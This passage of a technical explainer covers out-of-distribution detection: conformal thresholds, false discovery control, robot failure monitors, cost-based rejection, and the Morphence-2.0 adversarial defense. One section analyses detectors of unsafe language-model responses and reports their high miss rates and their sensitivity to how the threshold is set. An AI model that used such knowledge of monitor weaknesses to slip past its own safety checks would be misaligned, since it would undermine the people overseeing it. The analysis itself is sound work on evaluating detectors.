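Setting the threshold on inputs kept out of the fit solves the problem without any formula, because their scores are inflated in the same way as those of new inputs. Holding out 1,000 of the 50,000 images would raise the average score of new inputs by only about 2, so the smaller fitting set hardly matters. The encoder can cause the same problem as the covariance, because training may arrange the features of training images differently from those of new images. SSD's algorithm therefore sets the calibration images aside before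 it trains the encoder. If the encoder is frozen and was trained on neither the fitting images nor the calibration images, the calibration images only need to be kept out of the mean and covariance.

Amich and colleagues choose the threshold using images they describe as a subset of the training data. If they also used those images to train the encoder or estimate the covariance, the false-flag rate on new images would be higher than the chosen percentile implies.

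### Many inputs and several detectors

A threshold answers only yes or no. A conformal p-value also shows how unusual an input is compared with the calibration set:

$$p(x) = \frac{1 + \#\{i : s_i \ge S(x)\}}{n+1}$$

The p-value's numerator is one more than the number of calibration inputs that score at least as high as $x$, and its denominator is one more than the total number of calibration inputs. If 19 of 999 score at least as high, the p-value is 20/1,000, or 2%. By the same ranking argument, a benign input has a p-value of at most $\alpha$ with probability at most $\alpha$. Flagging every input with a p-value of 5% or less therefore flags a benign input with probability at most 5%, and is equivalent to the conformal rule. *ConfHit* (2026), which uses such p-values to select promising designs from a generative model, shows how the same construction underlies conformal prediction sets.

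The p-values are more useful when a detector screens many inputs together. When outliers are rare, most flags can be false even at a false-flag rate of 5%, as in the earlier example where only 6 of 56 flags were correct. A user who has to investigate each flag may prefer to limit the false discovery rate, the expected share of flags that are false.

The standard method is the Benjamini–Hochberg procedure. For $m$ inputs and a target $q$, it sorts the p-values from smallest to largest, finds the largest $j$ for which

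$$p_{(j)} \le \frac{jq}{m}$$

and flags the $j$ inputs with the smallest p-values. Suppose ten inputs have p-values of 0.001, 0.004, 0.015, 0.045, 0.2, 0.3, 0.45, 0.6, 0.8 and 0.9, and $q$ is 10%. The limits are then 0.01, 0.02, 0.03, 0.04 and so on. The third p-value is below its limit, but the fourth and all later ones are above theirs, so the procedure flags three inputs. A fixed cut-off of 5% would have flagged four.

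Benjamini and Hochberg's original guarantee was for independent p-values, but conformal p-values are dependent because they all use the same calibration set. If the calibration scores happen to be low, every new input looks more unusual. Bates and colleagues proved that this dependence is positive, which roughly means the p-values tend to rise and fall together, and that the Benjamini-Hochberg procedure still controls the false discovery rate. Like the basic conformal guarantee, this result holds on average over calibration sets, which the researchers call a relatively weak sense of control. They therefore construct a second kind of p-value that is valid for the particular calibration set being used.

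The calibration set also has to be large enough. No conformal p-value can be smaller than $1/(n+1)$, which is 0.001 for 999 calibration inputs. With 10,000 new inputs and a $q$ of 10%, the limit for the $j$-th smallest p-value is $j$/100,000. With 999 calibration inputs, the procedure therefore flags nothing unless at least 100 new inputs score above the entire calibration set. With 9,999, 10 would be enough. *Structure-Adaptive Conformal Inference for Large-Scale Out-of-Distribution Testing* (2026) extends the approach by weighting the p-values, so that the limit can be less strict for inputs more likely to be outliers.

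Running several detectors on one input can also increase the share of benign inputs flagged. In *Conformalized Tree-Based Gradient Ensembles for Out-of-Distribution Detection and Plausible Recourse*, Ali (2026) checks proposed changes to a person's financial record with three outlier scores, each with its own 5% conformal threshold, and accepts a proposal only if it passes all three. The 5% guarantee applies to each detector separately, so together the three could flag as many as 15% of benign inputs. On real records with favourable outcomes from an income data set, the three detectors flagged 7.1%, 4.4% and 6.4%, so the share flagged by at least one was between 7.1% and 17.9%, depending on how much the flags overlapped.

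Bomatter and colleagues avoid this by combining the statistics first and calibrating the combined score. They also tested a shortcut that corrects for using two statistics by assuming they are independent. It worked well for the two in their detector, which measure different properties. When both statistics measured departures from a Gaussian shape, the shortcut flagged far fewer benign inputs than intended, while calibration on held-out data remained accurate.

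### Thresholds for sequences

A robot or a video monitor produces a new score at every time step, and the user wants few false alarms over a whole task. A 5% false-alarm rate per step is too high. If the steps were independent, the monitor would raise at least one alarm in 99.4% of normal 100-step sequences. Real steps are correlated, so the true figure is hard to predict and the steps can't be treated as exchangeable.

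The solution is to reduce each sequence to its highest score. A constant threshold raises an alarm during a sequence exactly when this maximum exceeds it, so the user can apply the conformal rule to the maxima of $n$ normal sequences. The guarantee then requires whole sequences to be exchangeable, but the scores within each sequence can be correlated in any way. Longer sequences tend to have higher maxima, so the calibration sequences need the same mix of lengths as later ones.

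Ward, Ho and colleagues (2026), in *Foundational World Models Accurately Detect Bimanual Manipulator Failures*, use this rule for a two-armed robot that plugs in cables in a data centre. They train a network on recordings of normal work to predict what the cameras and joint sensors will register next, and the outlier score is the network's estimate of its uncertainty. The monitor smooths the score over 50 steps and takes the maximum for each recording. With a threshold meant to accept 85% of normal recordings, it accepted 87.9% on average and detected 95.1% of failures, most of which were dropped cables.

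Results varied widely around the average, with a standard deviation of 17 points across 32 random splits of the data. Each threshold came from only seven normal recordings. With seven inputs and an $\alpha$ of 15%, the conformal rule sets the threshold at the highest score. Under the Beta distribution, the realised false-flag rate then falls between 0.4% and 41% for 95% of calibration sets.

Small sample sizes may not be the only problem. Ward and colleagues also tested a detector with random scores, which accepted 55.3% of normal recordings on average. The conformal guarantee applies to random scores too, and averaging over random splits should bring the result close to its expected value. Even if the threshold were set without the $n+1$ correction, at the sixth of seven scores, a detector should accept about 75%. Ward and colleagues suspect that the calibration and evaluation recordings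 differ. Whatever the cause, their results are weak evidence about how well the rule achieves its guaranteed acceptance rate.

Podolinsky, Yang and colleagues (2026) ran a larger test in *Failure Prediction and Classification in Vision-Language-Action Models via Calibrated Latent Probing*. They monitored networks that control a robot arm from camera images and written instructions. Unlike a self-supervised detector, their monitor learns from labelled failures, but it uses the same threshold rule. They repeated the experiment 14 times, calibrating on 66 to 90 successful attempts each time. The table shows how the maximum-score rule performed on new attempts at familiar tasks.

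| Target false-flag rate | Average realised rate | Runs that met the target |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 9.3% | 57% |
| 20% | 19.2% | 57% |
| 30% | 28.6% | 57% |
| 50% | 46.1% | 71% |

Podolinsky and colleagues fairly warn that a rule which meets its target in little more than half of the runs can give users a false sense of safety. The rule still met its guarantee, which applies to the average rate, and that average was below the target in all four rows. With 80 calibration inputs and a target of 10%, the Beta distribution predicts that about 55% of calibration sets will give a true rate of 10% or less, close to the 57% observed.

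A constant threshold has to be higher than the peaks of normal activity, so it may miss a failure that occurs while scores are usually low. Some monitors therefore vary the threshold over time. *Robot-WATCHDOG* (2026) averages the scores of normal episodes at each moment, finds each calibration episode's largest departure from this average, and sets the threshold above the average by a quantile of those departures. It uses the ordinary quantile without the $n+1$ correction, and so describes its false-flag rate as approximate. The correction makes almost no difference with 1,000 calibration episodes. With 20 episodes and a target of 5%, omitting it means using the second-largest departure instead of the largest, which raises the expected rate from 4.8% to 9.5%.

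A user who has examples of failure can also set a limit on misses. Podolinsky and colleagues do this with Learn-then-Test, which checks a list of candidate thresholds against the calibration successes and failures. It accepts a threshold only if statistical tests reject the possibility that either error rate is worse than its target, and it returns no threshold if none passes. In one setting, they required at most 20% false flags and timely detection of at least 35% of failures, with 90% confidence. The method found a threshold in 7 of the 14 runs, and all seven met both targets on familiar tasks. The thresholds were conservative, with average rates of 10.4% for false flags and 58.1% for timely detection. The maximum-score rule, which gave a threshold in every run, averaged 19.2% and 72.9%. When false flags were limited to 10%, Learn-then-Test could not certify even a 10% detection rate in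 half of the runs.

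## False flags on benign inputs against missed unfamiliar inputs

Lowering a detector's threshold keeps every existing flag and can add new ones, so the false-flag rate cannot fall and the miss rate cannot rise. Changing the threshold only moves the detector along its receiver operating characteristic (ROC) curve. Reducing both errors at once requires a better score, which has a different curve.

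When its threshold is set to wrongly flag 5% of benign inputs, SSD trained on CIFAR-10 misses 2.0% of house numbers but 50.7% of CIFAR-100 pictures. At the same false-flag rate, the CIFAR-100 miss rate falls to 38.5% when Sehwag and colleagues train the encoder with labels, to 39.4% when they give the detector five examples of each unfamiliar class, and to 34.6% when they do both.

A higher AUROC doesn't always reduce misses at the threshold in use. With CIFAR-100 as training data and CIFAR-10 as the OOD set, labels raised the AUROC slightly, but the miss rate at 5% false flags stayed at about 89%. The improvement was at higher false-flag rates.

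### When unfamiliar inputs are rare

Suppose a service receives a million inputs, of which 1,000 are unfamiliar. With SSD's figures for CIFAR-100, the detector flags 5% of the 999,000 benign inputs, which makes 49,950 false flags, and catches 493 of the unfamiliar inputs. Fewer than one flag in 100 is correct. In general, if $\pi$ is the share of inputs that are OOD, $f$ the false-flag rate and $m$ the miss rate, the share of flags that are correct is

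$$\frac{\pi(1-m)}{\pi(1-m) + (1-\pi)f}$$

For half of the flags to be correct, the detector would have to catch the same 493 inputs with a false-flag rate of only 0.05%. A stricter threshold reduces both false flags and catches, and the table gives estimates of each. The 5% row uses measured rates, while the other rows assume bell-shaped scores that match SSD's AUROC and its miss rate at 5% false flags.

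| False-flag rate | False flags | House numbers caught (of 1,000) | CIFAR-100 pictures caught (of 1,000) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 999 | 729 | 23 |
| 1% | 9,990 | 915 | 172 |
| 5% | 49,950 | 980 | 493 |
| 20% | 199,800 | 998 | 860 |

A strict threshold that falsely flags 0.1% of benign inputs works fairly well when the unfamiliar inputs are house numbers, with about 42% of the flags correct. For CIFAR-100 pictures, only about 2% of the flags are correct at the same false-flag rate, and the detector misses nearly all of the pictures.

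This problem is easy to miss in benchmarks because they contain so many outliers. *Reject option models comprising out-of-distribution detection* (Franc, Prusa and Paplham, 2023) describes the OOD share in common test sets as unrealistically high, often above 50%. CIFAR-10 has 10,000 test images and the house-number set has 26,032, so a test that uses all of them is 72% OOD. With equal numbers of CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 pictures, 91% of SSD's flags would be correct, even though its error rates are the same as in the million-input example.

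The word "precision" can also mislead here. Franc and colleagues count in-distribution inputs as positives, so their precision is the share of accepted inputs that are in-distribution. In the example it is 99.95%, but accepting every input would give 99.90%.

### Weighing the errors by their cost

Whether catching 493 unfamiliar inputs justifies 49,950 false flags depends on how harmful each error is. If a miss is 100 times as harmful as a false flag, the 1,000 misses of a service without a detector do as much harm as 100,000 false flags. With SSD's figures for CIFAR-100, the remaining 507 misses are equivalent to 50,700 false flags, and adding the 49,950 actual false flags brings the total to 100,650, which is slightly worse than having no detector. At this threshold, the detector is worth using only if a miss is more than about 101 times as harmful as a false flag.

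The same reasoning gives a rule for the best decision at each score. Let $c_F$ be the cost of a false flag and $c_M$ the cost of a miss, and let $p_{\text{in}}(s)$ and $p_{\text{out}}(s)$ be the densities of the score among in-distribution and OOD inputs. An input with score $s$ is OOD with a probability proportional to $\pi\,p_{\text{out}}(s)$ and benign with a probability proportional to $(1-\pi)\,p_{\text{in}}(s)$. Accepting it therefore has an expected cost proportional to $c_M\,\pi\,p_{\text{out}}(s)$, while flagging it has one proportional to $c_F\,(1-\pi)\,p_{\text{in}}(s)$. Flagging is cheaper when

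$$\frac{p_{\text{out}}(s)}{p_{\text{in}}(s)} > \frac{c_F\,(1-\pi)}{c_M\,\pi}$$

With 1,000 unfamiliar inputs in a million and a cost ratio of 100, the right-hand side is 9.99, so the detector should flag an input only if its score is at least about ten times as likely among OOD inputs as among benign ones. With the bell-shaped scores used in the table, this threshold falsely flags about 0.7% of benign inputs and misses 11% of house numbers. The total cost is about 17,700, compared with 51,950 at a 5% false-flag rate. For CIFAR-100 pictures, even the best threshold would only reduce the cost from 100,000 to about 91,700.

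The rule amounts to a single threshold only if the density ratio rises with the score. If some outliers have unusually low scores, it may be best to flag inputs at both ends of the range.

Franc and colleagues prove a more general version of the rule, which also takes account of the classifier's own mistakes. If $r(x)$ is the expected cost of the best available label for an in-distribution input $x$, and $g(x)$ is the ratio of the OOD density to the in-distribution density at $x$, the system should refuse to answer when

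$$r(x) + c_M\,\frac{\pi}{1-\pi}\,g(x) > c_F$$

Here $c_M$ is the extra loss from answering an OOD input instead of refusing it. When $r(x) = 0$, this is the rule above with inputs in place of scores. An input can also be in-distribution but so ambiguous that refusing it has a lower expected loss than guessing.

So the best detector doesn't necessarily make the best system. In a simulated example, Franc and colleagues required systems to accept at least 70% of in-distribution inputs and at most 20% of OOD inputs. A score based on the density ratio alone had the highest AUROC, but the error rate on the accepted in-distribution inputs was 15.7%. Combining it with the classifier's expected error reduced this to 13.3%. The gain was negligible on real images. With CIFAR-10 as training data and CIFAR-100 as the OOD set, combining a nearest-neighbour score with classifier confidence reduced the error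 rate from 0.665% to 0.652%.

The cost-based approach is older than OOD detection. *Optimal strategies for reject option classifiers* (2021) credits it to a 1970 paper by Chow, in which a classifier abstains when the expected cost of an error exceeds the cost of abstaining. The 2021 paper also notes that these costs are hard to state when they have different units. A hospital, for example, may have to weigh a missed abnormality against ten minutes of a doctor's time.

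In outlier detection, the share of OOD inputs is rarely known in advance, and a tenfold error in a small share changes the required density ratio about tenfold. The density $p_{\text{out}}$ is even harder to obtain, because estimating it requires a representative sample of outliers that may not have been observed yet.

Franc and colleagues suggest setting limits on the error rates instead of deciding how much worse one kind of error is than the other. But the limits may be impossible to meet. For example, no threshold for SSD would keep false flags at 5% and misses of CIFAR-100 pictures below 50%.

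### Adversarial examples as outliers

Most of these difficulties are smaller in Morphence-2.0, where Amich and colleagues use SSD to choose a classifier for each image rather than to reject images. False flags and misses then do the same kind of harm, by raising the chance of a wrong answer. The design assumes that most adversarial examples are OOD.

Abbasi and Gagné (2018), in *Out-distribution training confers robustness to deep neural networks*, suggest that adversarial examples may exist because classifiers make confident decisions even where they had no training data. They trained a network to recognise out-of-distribution inputs, and it also detected adversarial examples from simple one-step attacks, although its training data included no adversarial examples.

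But an adversarial example is by design very close to a normal image, so it will stand out only if the encoder magnifies the difference. An attack meant to change a classifier's answer doesn't have to move the image far in the features of SSD's encoder, which is a different network trained on a different task. An attacker can also target the detector itself. The survey *Out-of-Distribution Data* (2024) distinguishes alterations meant to deceive a classifier from those meant to evade a detector. According to *Robust Out-of-distribution Detection for Neural Networks* (2020), small deliberate changes can make detectors reject benign inputs and accept OOD ones.

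### The design of Morphence-2.0

Morphence-2.0 is meant to be a moving target. It replaces a single classifier with a pool of ten, so an attack that succeeds once may fail the next time. Each member of the pool is a copy of a base classifier with random noise added to its weights, retrained on its own set of rotated or shifted images. After 1,000 queries, the system replaces the pool with a new one.

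Some members also receive adversarial training, in which they learn from attacked images with the correct labels. This makes them more resistant to attacks but less accurate on clean images. When Amich and colleagues trained a single CIFAR-10 classifier this way, its accuracy on clean images fell from 83.63% to 75.37%. The pool therefore mixes members with and without adversarial training. In the main comparison, nine of the ten members receive it for CIFAR-10 and five of the ten for MNIST, a set of handwritten digits.

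If the Mahalanobis score that SSD gives an image reaches the threshold, the system uses the prediction of the most confident hardened member. Otherwise, it uses that of the most confident ordinary member. An earlier version, Morphence-1.0, used the most confident member of the whole pool. On CIFAR-10, it used ordinary members for 91% of clean images, as intended, but also for almost all images altered by PGD, a widely used attack, and 58% of those altered by another attack, FGSM.

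Amich and colleagues tested both versions with 5,000 images from each data set. The table shows the percentage of correct answers on CIFAR-10.

| Images | Ordinary classifier | Hardened classifier | Pool without SSD | Pool with SSD, 95th percentile | Pool with SSD, 90th percentile |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | 83.63 | 75.37 | 82.65 | 83.34 | 79.44 |
| FGSM | 19.98 | 36.62 | 38.78 | 46.82 | 46.82 |
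| PGD | 10.13 | 14.47 | 10.28 | 28.19 | 52.04 |
| C&W | 1.25 | 1.34 | 40.91 | 45.08 | 44.67 |
| SPSA | 38.96 | 59.08 | 62.83 | 70.06 | 75.13 |

Lowering the threshold from the 95th to the 90th percentile of benign scores raised the share of PGD images that reached hardened members from 44% to 100%. Accuracy on PGD images rose from 28.19% to 52.04%, while accuracy on clean images fell from 83.34% to 79.44%.

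Routing accounts for nearly all of the gain on PGD images. The hardened members classified 52.04% of these images correctly when they received all of them, compared with 10.13% for an ordinary classifier. If 44% of the images go to the hardened members and the rest to an ordinary classifier, the expected accuracy is 28.6%, close to the observed 28.19%. At both thresholds, the system detected every FGSM image and sent it to hardened members, but it still classified fewer than half of them correctly.

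In the table, the lower threshold loses 3.90 points of accuracy on clean images and gains 23.85 on PGD images, so it gives more correct answers overall only if more than 14% of queries are PGD attacks. For SPSA attacks, the share must exceed 43%. The lower threshold brings no gain against FGSM or C&W. A service that is rarely attacked would do better with the 95th percentile, unless wrong answers on attacked images do much more harm than wrong answers on clean ones. If they do ten times as much harm, the lower threshold is better once PGD attacks exceed about 1.6% of queries.

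On MNIST, Amich and colleagues report that SSD sent all clean images to ordinary members and all FGSM and PGD images to hardened ones at both thresholds. Accuracy was 99.58% on clean images. On PGD images it was 94.08%, compared with 58.02% for the pool without SSD. But routing by SSD lowered accuracy on C&W images from 97.75% to 92.28% at the 95th percentile and to 96.41% at the 90th.

### Do the thresholds behave as percentiles should?

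A threshold at the 95th percentile of benign scores should flag about 5% of new benign images, and one at the 90th about 10%. On CIFAR-10, the 95th-percentile threshold sent 8% of clean images to hardened members. With 5,000 test images, random variation in the test set alone would rarely shift the rate by more than 0.6 percentage points. The excess could come from a small calibration set or from calibrating on images also used to train the detector.

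The result for the 90th percentile is harder to explain. If the lower threshold had flagged only another 5% of clean images, accuracy on those images would have had to fall by 78 points to lower overall accuracy by 3.90 points. Hardening the single classifier lowered its accuracy by only 8.26 points on average. At that rate, the lower threshold would have had to move about 47% of all clean images to hardened members. The share could be smaller if hardened members are especially bad at the unusual images that get high scores, as they may be, but the false-flag rate was probably still well above 10%.

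The MNIST result deviates in the other direction, with too few flags. A threshold at the 95th percentile should flag about 250 of the 5,000 clean digits, and one at the 90th about 500, yet essentially none went to hardened members. This is practically impossible if the calibration and test images come from the same source and the threshold is the stated percentile. Either the new digits scored systematically lower than the calibration digits, or the procedure differed from its description. Either way, the perfect routing is weak evidence of how a percentile threshold would perform on other data.

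The FGSM attack on CIFAR-10 informed the recommended range of percentiles. The evaluation reused that attack and data set, and detection was perfect. PGD had not informed the choice, and the 95th percentile missed 56% of PGD images made from the same photographs. The range therefore suited one attack but not the other.

### How strong were the attacks?

All the attacks could change each pixel by up to 0.3 on a scale from 0 to 1, which is unusually large for CIFAR-10. A common limit is 8/255, or about 0.03. Among the CIFAR-10 detectors surveyed in *Detecting Adversarial Examples Is (Nearly) As Hard As Classifying Them* (Tramèr, 2021), none with a per-pixel limit went beyond 26/255, or about 0.1. Larger changes make it easier to fool a classifier, but they probably also move an image further from the training data, making it easier to detect. SSD's miss rate at the usual limit could therefore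 be much higher. A test with random changes of the same size would help show whether SSD responds to the attack itself or just to the amount of distortion.

The FGSM, PGD and C&W attacks also had an easier target than the whole system. They used full knowledge of the base classifier but did not target the pool or the SSD encoder, and an image made to fool one classifier often fails to fool another. In a separate test with a pool of four and no hardened members, accuracy on C&W images was already about 42% on CIFAR-10 and 91% on MNIST, compared with roughly zero for the base classifiers, so much of the protection against C&W did not come from detection.

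SPSA queried Morphence-2.0 directly, and the system classified at least 70% of the resulting CIFAR-10 images correctly. But SPSA was the weakest of the four attacks on the ordinary CIFAR-10 classifier. Replacing the pool gave limited protection against images that had already fooled an earlier pool. About 79% of them still fooled later pools on CIFAR-10, compared with 13% on MNIST.

Attackers who take a detector into account generally do better than those who ignore it. Most of the detectors in Tramèr's survey had been tested only on fixed attacks, and stronger attacks later broke many of them. Tramèr also proves a result that helps to judge claims that a detector is robust. If a system answers clean images correctly and, for any change up to size $\epsilon$, either answers correctly or rejects the image, then one can build a classifier that never rejects and is correct for any change up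 to $\epsilon/2$.

The new classifier first runs the system on an altered image within $\epsilon/2$ of the original. If the system rejects the image, the classifier searches all inputs within $\epsilon/2$ of the altered image for one that the system accepts, and uses the system's answer for that input. The search must succeed because the original image is in range. Any input it finds is at most $\epsilon$ from the original, so the accepted answer is correct.

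The search is far too slow to use, but it needs no additional training data, and Tramèr argues that robust classifiers are currently limited more by data than by computing power. A detector is therefore suspect if its claimed results imply a classifier far more robust than the best one available, as they did for 12 of the 14 published detectors he examined. One was the Mahalanobis detector of Lee and colleagues, whose results implied an accuracy of at least 81% for changes up to 10/255, compared with 59% for the best classifier.

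Morphence-2.0's CIFAR-10 results fail the same check if we assume they hold for all attacks. Tramèr estimates a detector's robust accuracy by subtracting its false-flag rate, its miss rate and the classifier's ordinary error rate from 100%. With the threshold at the 90th percentile, the nominal false-flag rate is 10%, so no misses and an error rate of 16.4% give a robust accuracy of about 74% for changes up to 0.3. This would imply a classifier that is 74% accurate for changes up to half that size, 0.15 or 38/255, whereas the best one in Tramèr's comparison reached only 44% at 13/255. The attacks were much more likely too weak to reveal the detector's true miss rate. The experiment is still good evidence of how the threshold trades clean accuracy for protection against these particular attacks.

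### A detector for unsafe language-model responses

The same trade-off appears in text. In a September 2026 study, Chen and colleagues fitted detectors only to safe examples and tested them on six language models. For each response, they recorded the model's internal activations at the last token (a word or part of a word). The safe set had about 206,000 examples per model, including mathematics, programming, general questions and correct refusals. The roughly 314,000 unsafe examples covered requests for harmful content, hateful language and attacks meant to bypass a model's safeguards.

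The two new detectors convert the activations into 16,384 features, of which only about 100 are typically active at once, and group the safe examples into clusters. FreqMask-KM scores a response by its distance from the nearest cluster centre, using only the features that are most often active in safe data. LearnedMask-LoRA learns separate adjustments for each cluster and scores a response by how badly it reconstructs the response's activations. The table gives miss rates in per cent at a 5% false-flag rate, averaged over the three kinds of unsafe example. The last column shows results for a classifier trained on labelled unsafe examples.

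| Language model | FreqMask-KM | LearnedMask-LoRA | Mahalanobis | Trained with unsafe labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2 1.5B | 71.3 | 64.1 | 73.6 | 12.4 |
| Ministral 8B | 32.5 | 31.5 | 54.2 | 3.6 |
| LLaMA3 8B | 54.3 | 55.0 | 59.1 | 9.5 |
| Qwen3 8B | 57.1 | 41.9 | 54.2 | 4.3 |
| GPT-oss 20B | 46.5 | 28.1 | 57.9 | 5.2 |
| Gemma 4 26B | 73.6 | 35.8 | 35.9 | 5.8 |

The detectors without unsafe labels missed between 28% and 74% of unsafe responses. Their AUROCs look much better, but similar AUROCs can come with very different miss rates. FreqMask-KM had an AUROC of 91.4% on Ministral and 91.5% on Qwen3, but it missed 32.5% of unsafe responses on one and 57.1% on the other. Anyone choosing a detector should therefore compare miss rates at the false-flag rate they can accept.

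Using labels for unsafe responses greatly reduces misses, but most flags are still false when unsafe responses are rare. If 1,000 of a million responses were unsafe, FreqMask-KM on LLaMA3 would catch 457 of them and the labelled classifier would catch 905. Each would also raise 49,950 false flags, so fewer than 2% of its flags would be correct.

False flags become more common when safe responses cover unfamiliar subjects. Chen and colleagues tested two collections of harmless text that were absent from the safe set, one of everyday situations to complete and one of ordinary requests for help. With the threshold still set to flag 5% of familiar safe data, FreqMask-KM flagged between 12.3% of these examples on GPT-oss and 92.0% on Qwen2.

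Part of the cause is that a single threshold flags very different shares of safe responses in different clusters. On LLaMA3, 98 clusters had at least ten safe examples. The threshold flagged no safe responses in 71 of these clusters and more than half of the safe responses in seven others.

Moving the threshold or rescaling all the scores in the same way can't correct this, because the scores stay in the same order. Chen and colleagues instead gave each cluster $c$ its own correction, replacing the score $s$ with $a_c s + b_c$. This can change how responses in different clusters rank against each other, which changes the detector's ROC curve. They fitted the corrections on half of the familiar safe data and 1% each of the unsafe examples and the new harmless ones. For clusters with few labelled examples, the method keeps $a_c$ and $b_c$ close to values fitted to all clusters together.

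After this correction, FreqMask-KM flagged at most 4.1% of the new harmless examples on any model and caught between 68.1% and 97.8% of unsafe ones. But the improvement depends on labels, and 1% of the unsafe set is still about 3,100 examples. The test examples also came from the same two harmless collections and the same kinds of unsafe content as the labelled ones, so the result doesn't show how the detector would treat a third new subject.

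The size of the improvement is also uncertain. For Qwen3, FreqMask-KM has a catch rate of 42.9% at 5% false flags in the main results, but the uncorrected detector has a catch rate of 0.0% in the calibration experiment, apparently at the same setting. The main results average the three kinds of unsafe example equally, while the calibration experiment pools them. This difference could explain the gap only if nearly all of the unsafe examples were of one kind and the detector caught almost none of that kind.

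Chen and colleagues advise against replacing supervised safety systems with such a detector. They warn that an operator who sees too many false flags on legitimate new subjects may loosen the threshold, and the detector would then miss more unsafe responses.

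## Tolerable shift, and thresholds when the data drift

A classifier trained on clear photographs of trucks will eventually receive a picture of a truck in fog. Whether a detector should accept it depends on what counts as a tolerable shift, and researchers use at least three definitions. Under the first, a shift is tolerable as long as the outlier score stays below the threshold. Morphence-2.0 uses this definition when it sends low-scoring images to its ordinary classifiers. Under the second, a shift is tolerable if it resembles changes that people already know to be harmless, such as fog or a new camera. Under the third, a shift is tolerable if the classifier still answers correctly.

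Suppose the classifier knows trucks but not tractors, and fog is on the list of harmless changes. The definitions could then disagree as follows.

| Image | Score below threshold | On the list of harmless changes | Classifier correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Truck in light fog | No | Yes | Yes |
| Truck in dense fog | No | Yes | No |
| Tractor in clear light | Yes | No | No |

Fog lowers the contrast of the whole image, which can move its feature vector a long way, while a tractor on a sunny road has much in common with a truck. The score and the list differ on all three images.

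If the score alone decides which shifts are tolerable, the detector is right by definition, because whatever it accepts counts as tolerable. A list of harmless changes will always be incomplete. Whether the classifier's prediction is correct is closest to what most users care about, but nobody knows this when the input arrives, and it depends on how one interprets the labels. *ImageNet-OOD* (Yang, Zhang and Russakovsky, 2023) gives the example of a classifier trained on dogs and vehicles, which may have learned to separate animals from vehicles. It is then unclear whether a cat is a new kind of object or an unusual example of a known one.

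Published work is also divided on whether detectors should flag changes of appearance. *An Information-Theoretic Framework for Feature Construction in Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2025) argues that they should, because these changes can make a network unreliable. *Self-Aware Object Detection via Degradation Manifolds* (2026) describes a detector for departures from normal image quality, and explicitly does not try to predict whether the model is right about a given image. *Face4FairShifts* (2025), a collection of face images, counts changes of appearance as OOD in one task and as in-distribution in another. In *World Model Failure Classification and Anomaly Detection for Autonomous Inspection*, Ho, Ginting and colleagues (2026) count glare and shadow as OOD because they prevent a robot from reading gauges. A detector with a high AUROC in one of these studies could fail by the standards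 of another.

### What the scores respond to

Yang, Zhang and Russakovsky tested the same detectors under two of these definitions. In the first test, all images of familiar classes were in-distribution, however much their appearance had changed, and only new objects were OOD. In the second, an image was in-distribution only if the classifier labelled it correctly. The photographs of new objects came from the same larger collection as ImageNet, so they differed from the familiar ones in content but hardly in style. The table shows AUROCs in per cent, averaged over 13 networks trained with labels.

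| Familiar images | New objects: confidence | New objects: Mahalanobis | Errors: confidence | Errors: Mahalanobis |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary photographs | 79.8 | 64.8 | 86.9 | 65.9 |
| Corrupted photographs | 55.5 | 43.6 | 80.8 | 57.1 |
| Art and other renditions | 48.0 | 37.8 | 76.1 | 58.4 |
| Sketches | 46.4 | 30.7 | 76.8 | 51.0 |

The Mahalanobis score rated a sketch of a familiar object as stranger than a photograph of a new one in about 69 of 100 pairs. The nearest-neighbour score did worse, with an AUROC of 26.3%. Plain confidence also failed to separate new objects from sketches, but was still fairly good at finding the classifier's errors. The table doesn't show how a modern frozen encoder would do, because these networks were not self-supervised and the Mahalanobis score was already weak on ordinary photographs.

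In another example, zooming in on a photograph of an ostrich hardly changed the classifier's confidence, which fell from about 100% to 98%. By ViM, a score that combines features with the classifier's raw outputs, the original looked more familiar than 99% of the new objects, but the zoomed version looked more familiar than only 61.6% of them. This is a single image chosen to illustrate the problem. Networks with random weights provide stronger evidence. They have learned nothing, so no input should look more familiar than another. Yet the detectors consistently rated blurred images as OOD and noisy ones as in-distribution, while their AUROC for new objects stayed near 50%. Some of the sensitivity to appearance therefore exists before any training and comes from the structure of the network and the statistics of the images.

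### Full-spectrum benchmarks

A full-spectrum benchmark adds harmlessly shifted images to the in-distribution test set and leaves the OOD sets unchanged. *Full-Spectrum Out-of-Distribution Detection* introduced the idea using handwritten digits. On the original test, existing detectors were nearly perfect, and a score built only from low-level image statistics did even better. The existing detectors did worse once shifted digits counted as in-distribution.

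Zhang and colleagues built a larger version for ImageNet with three kinds of shifted image: corrupted photographs, renditions such as paintings, and ImageNet-V2, a new set of photographs of the same classes. The near-OOD AUROC of most detectors fell by more than 10%. The AUROC of plain confidence fell from 76.0% to 60.8% on near-OOD inputs and from 85.2% to 72.3% on far-OOD inputs. MOS, a method that sorts the classes into broader groups, had the smallest drop, from 72.9% to 66.2%. Training the classifier on mixtures of altered images helped, and combining this training with SHE, a score that compares features with stored training patterns, gave the best near-OOD result, 69.7%.

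Some of this loss comes from the definition of tolerable shift. The benchmark combines 45,000 ordinary images with about 50,000 shifted ones. The classifier labeled 76.2% of the ordinary images and 54.4% of the combined set correctly, which implies roughly 35% on the shifted images. A detector loses points for flagging the shifted images, although most of those flags would prevent a wrong answer. This makes the benchmark a poor guide for someone who has to use the classifier as it is, though it is a good test for someone who will improve the classifier until it can handle paintings and noise.

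Severe corruption lowers performance even on OOD sets that are normally easy. *Tracking the Discriminative Axis* (2026) reports average AUROCs of 63% to 72% for six standard detectors on strongly corrupted images, including house numbers and textures. At thresholds that accepted 95% of in-distribution images, the detectors missed 77% to 85% of the OOD ones.

Detectors flag fewer shifted images when the shift is mild. *From Local Geometry to Global Pseudo Labeling for Robust Positive Unlabeled Learning* (2026) measured how well detectors tell shifted ImageNet images from ordinary ones. Most AUROCs were between 54% and 59% for ImageNet-V2, whereas distance scores reached 85% to 87% on more strongly changed images. Lower AUROCs are better when the shifted images should be accepted. If the scores for ordinary and shifted images are normally distributed with equal variance, a threshold that flags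 5% of ordinary images would flag about 8% of shifted ones at an AUROC of 56%, and about 45% at an AUROC of 86%.

### How drift breaks a fixed threshold

Drift is a change in the source of the benign inputs after someone has set the threshold. A dirty lens or a new microphone, for example, can change every input at once, whereas in a benchmark the shifted images are a separate group.

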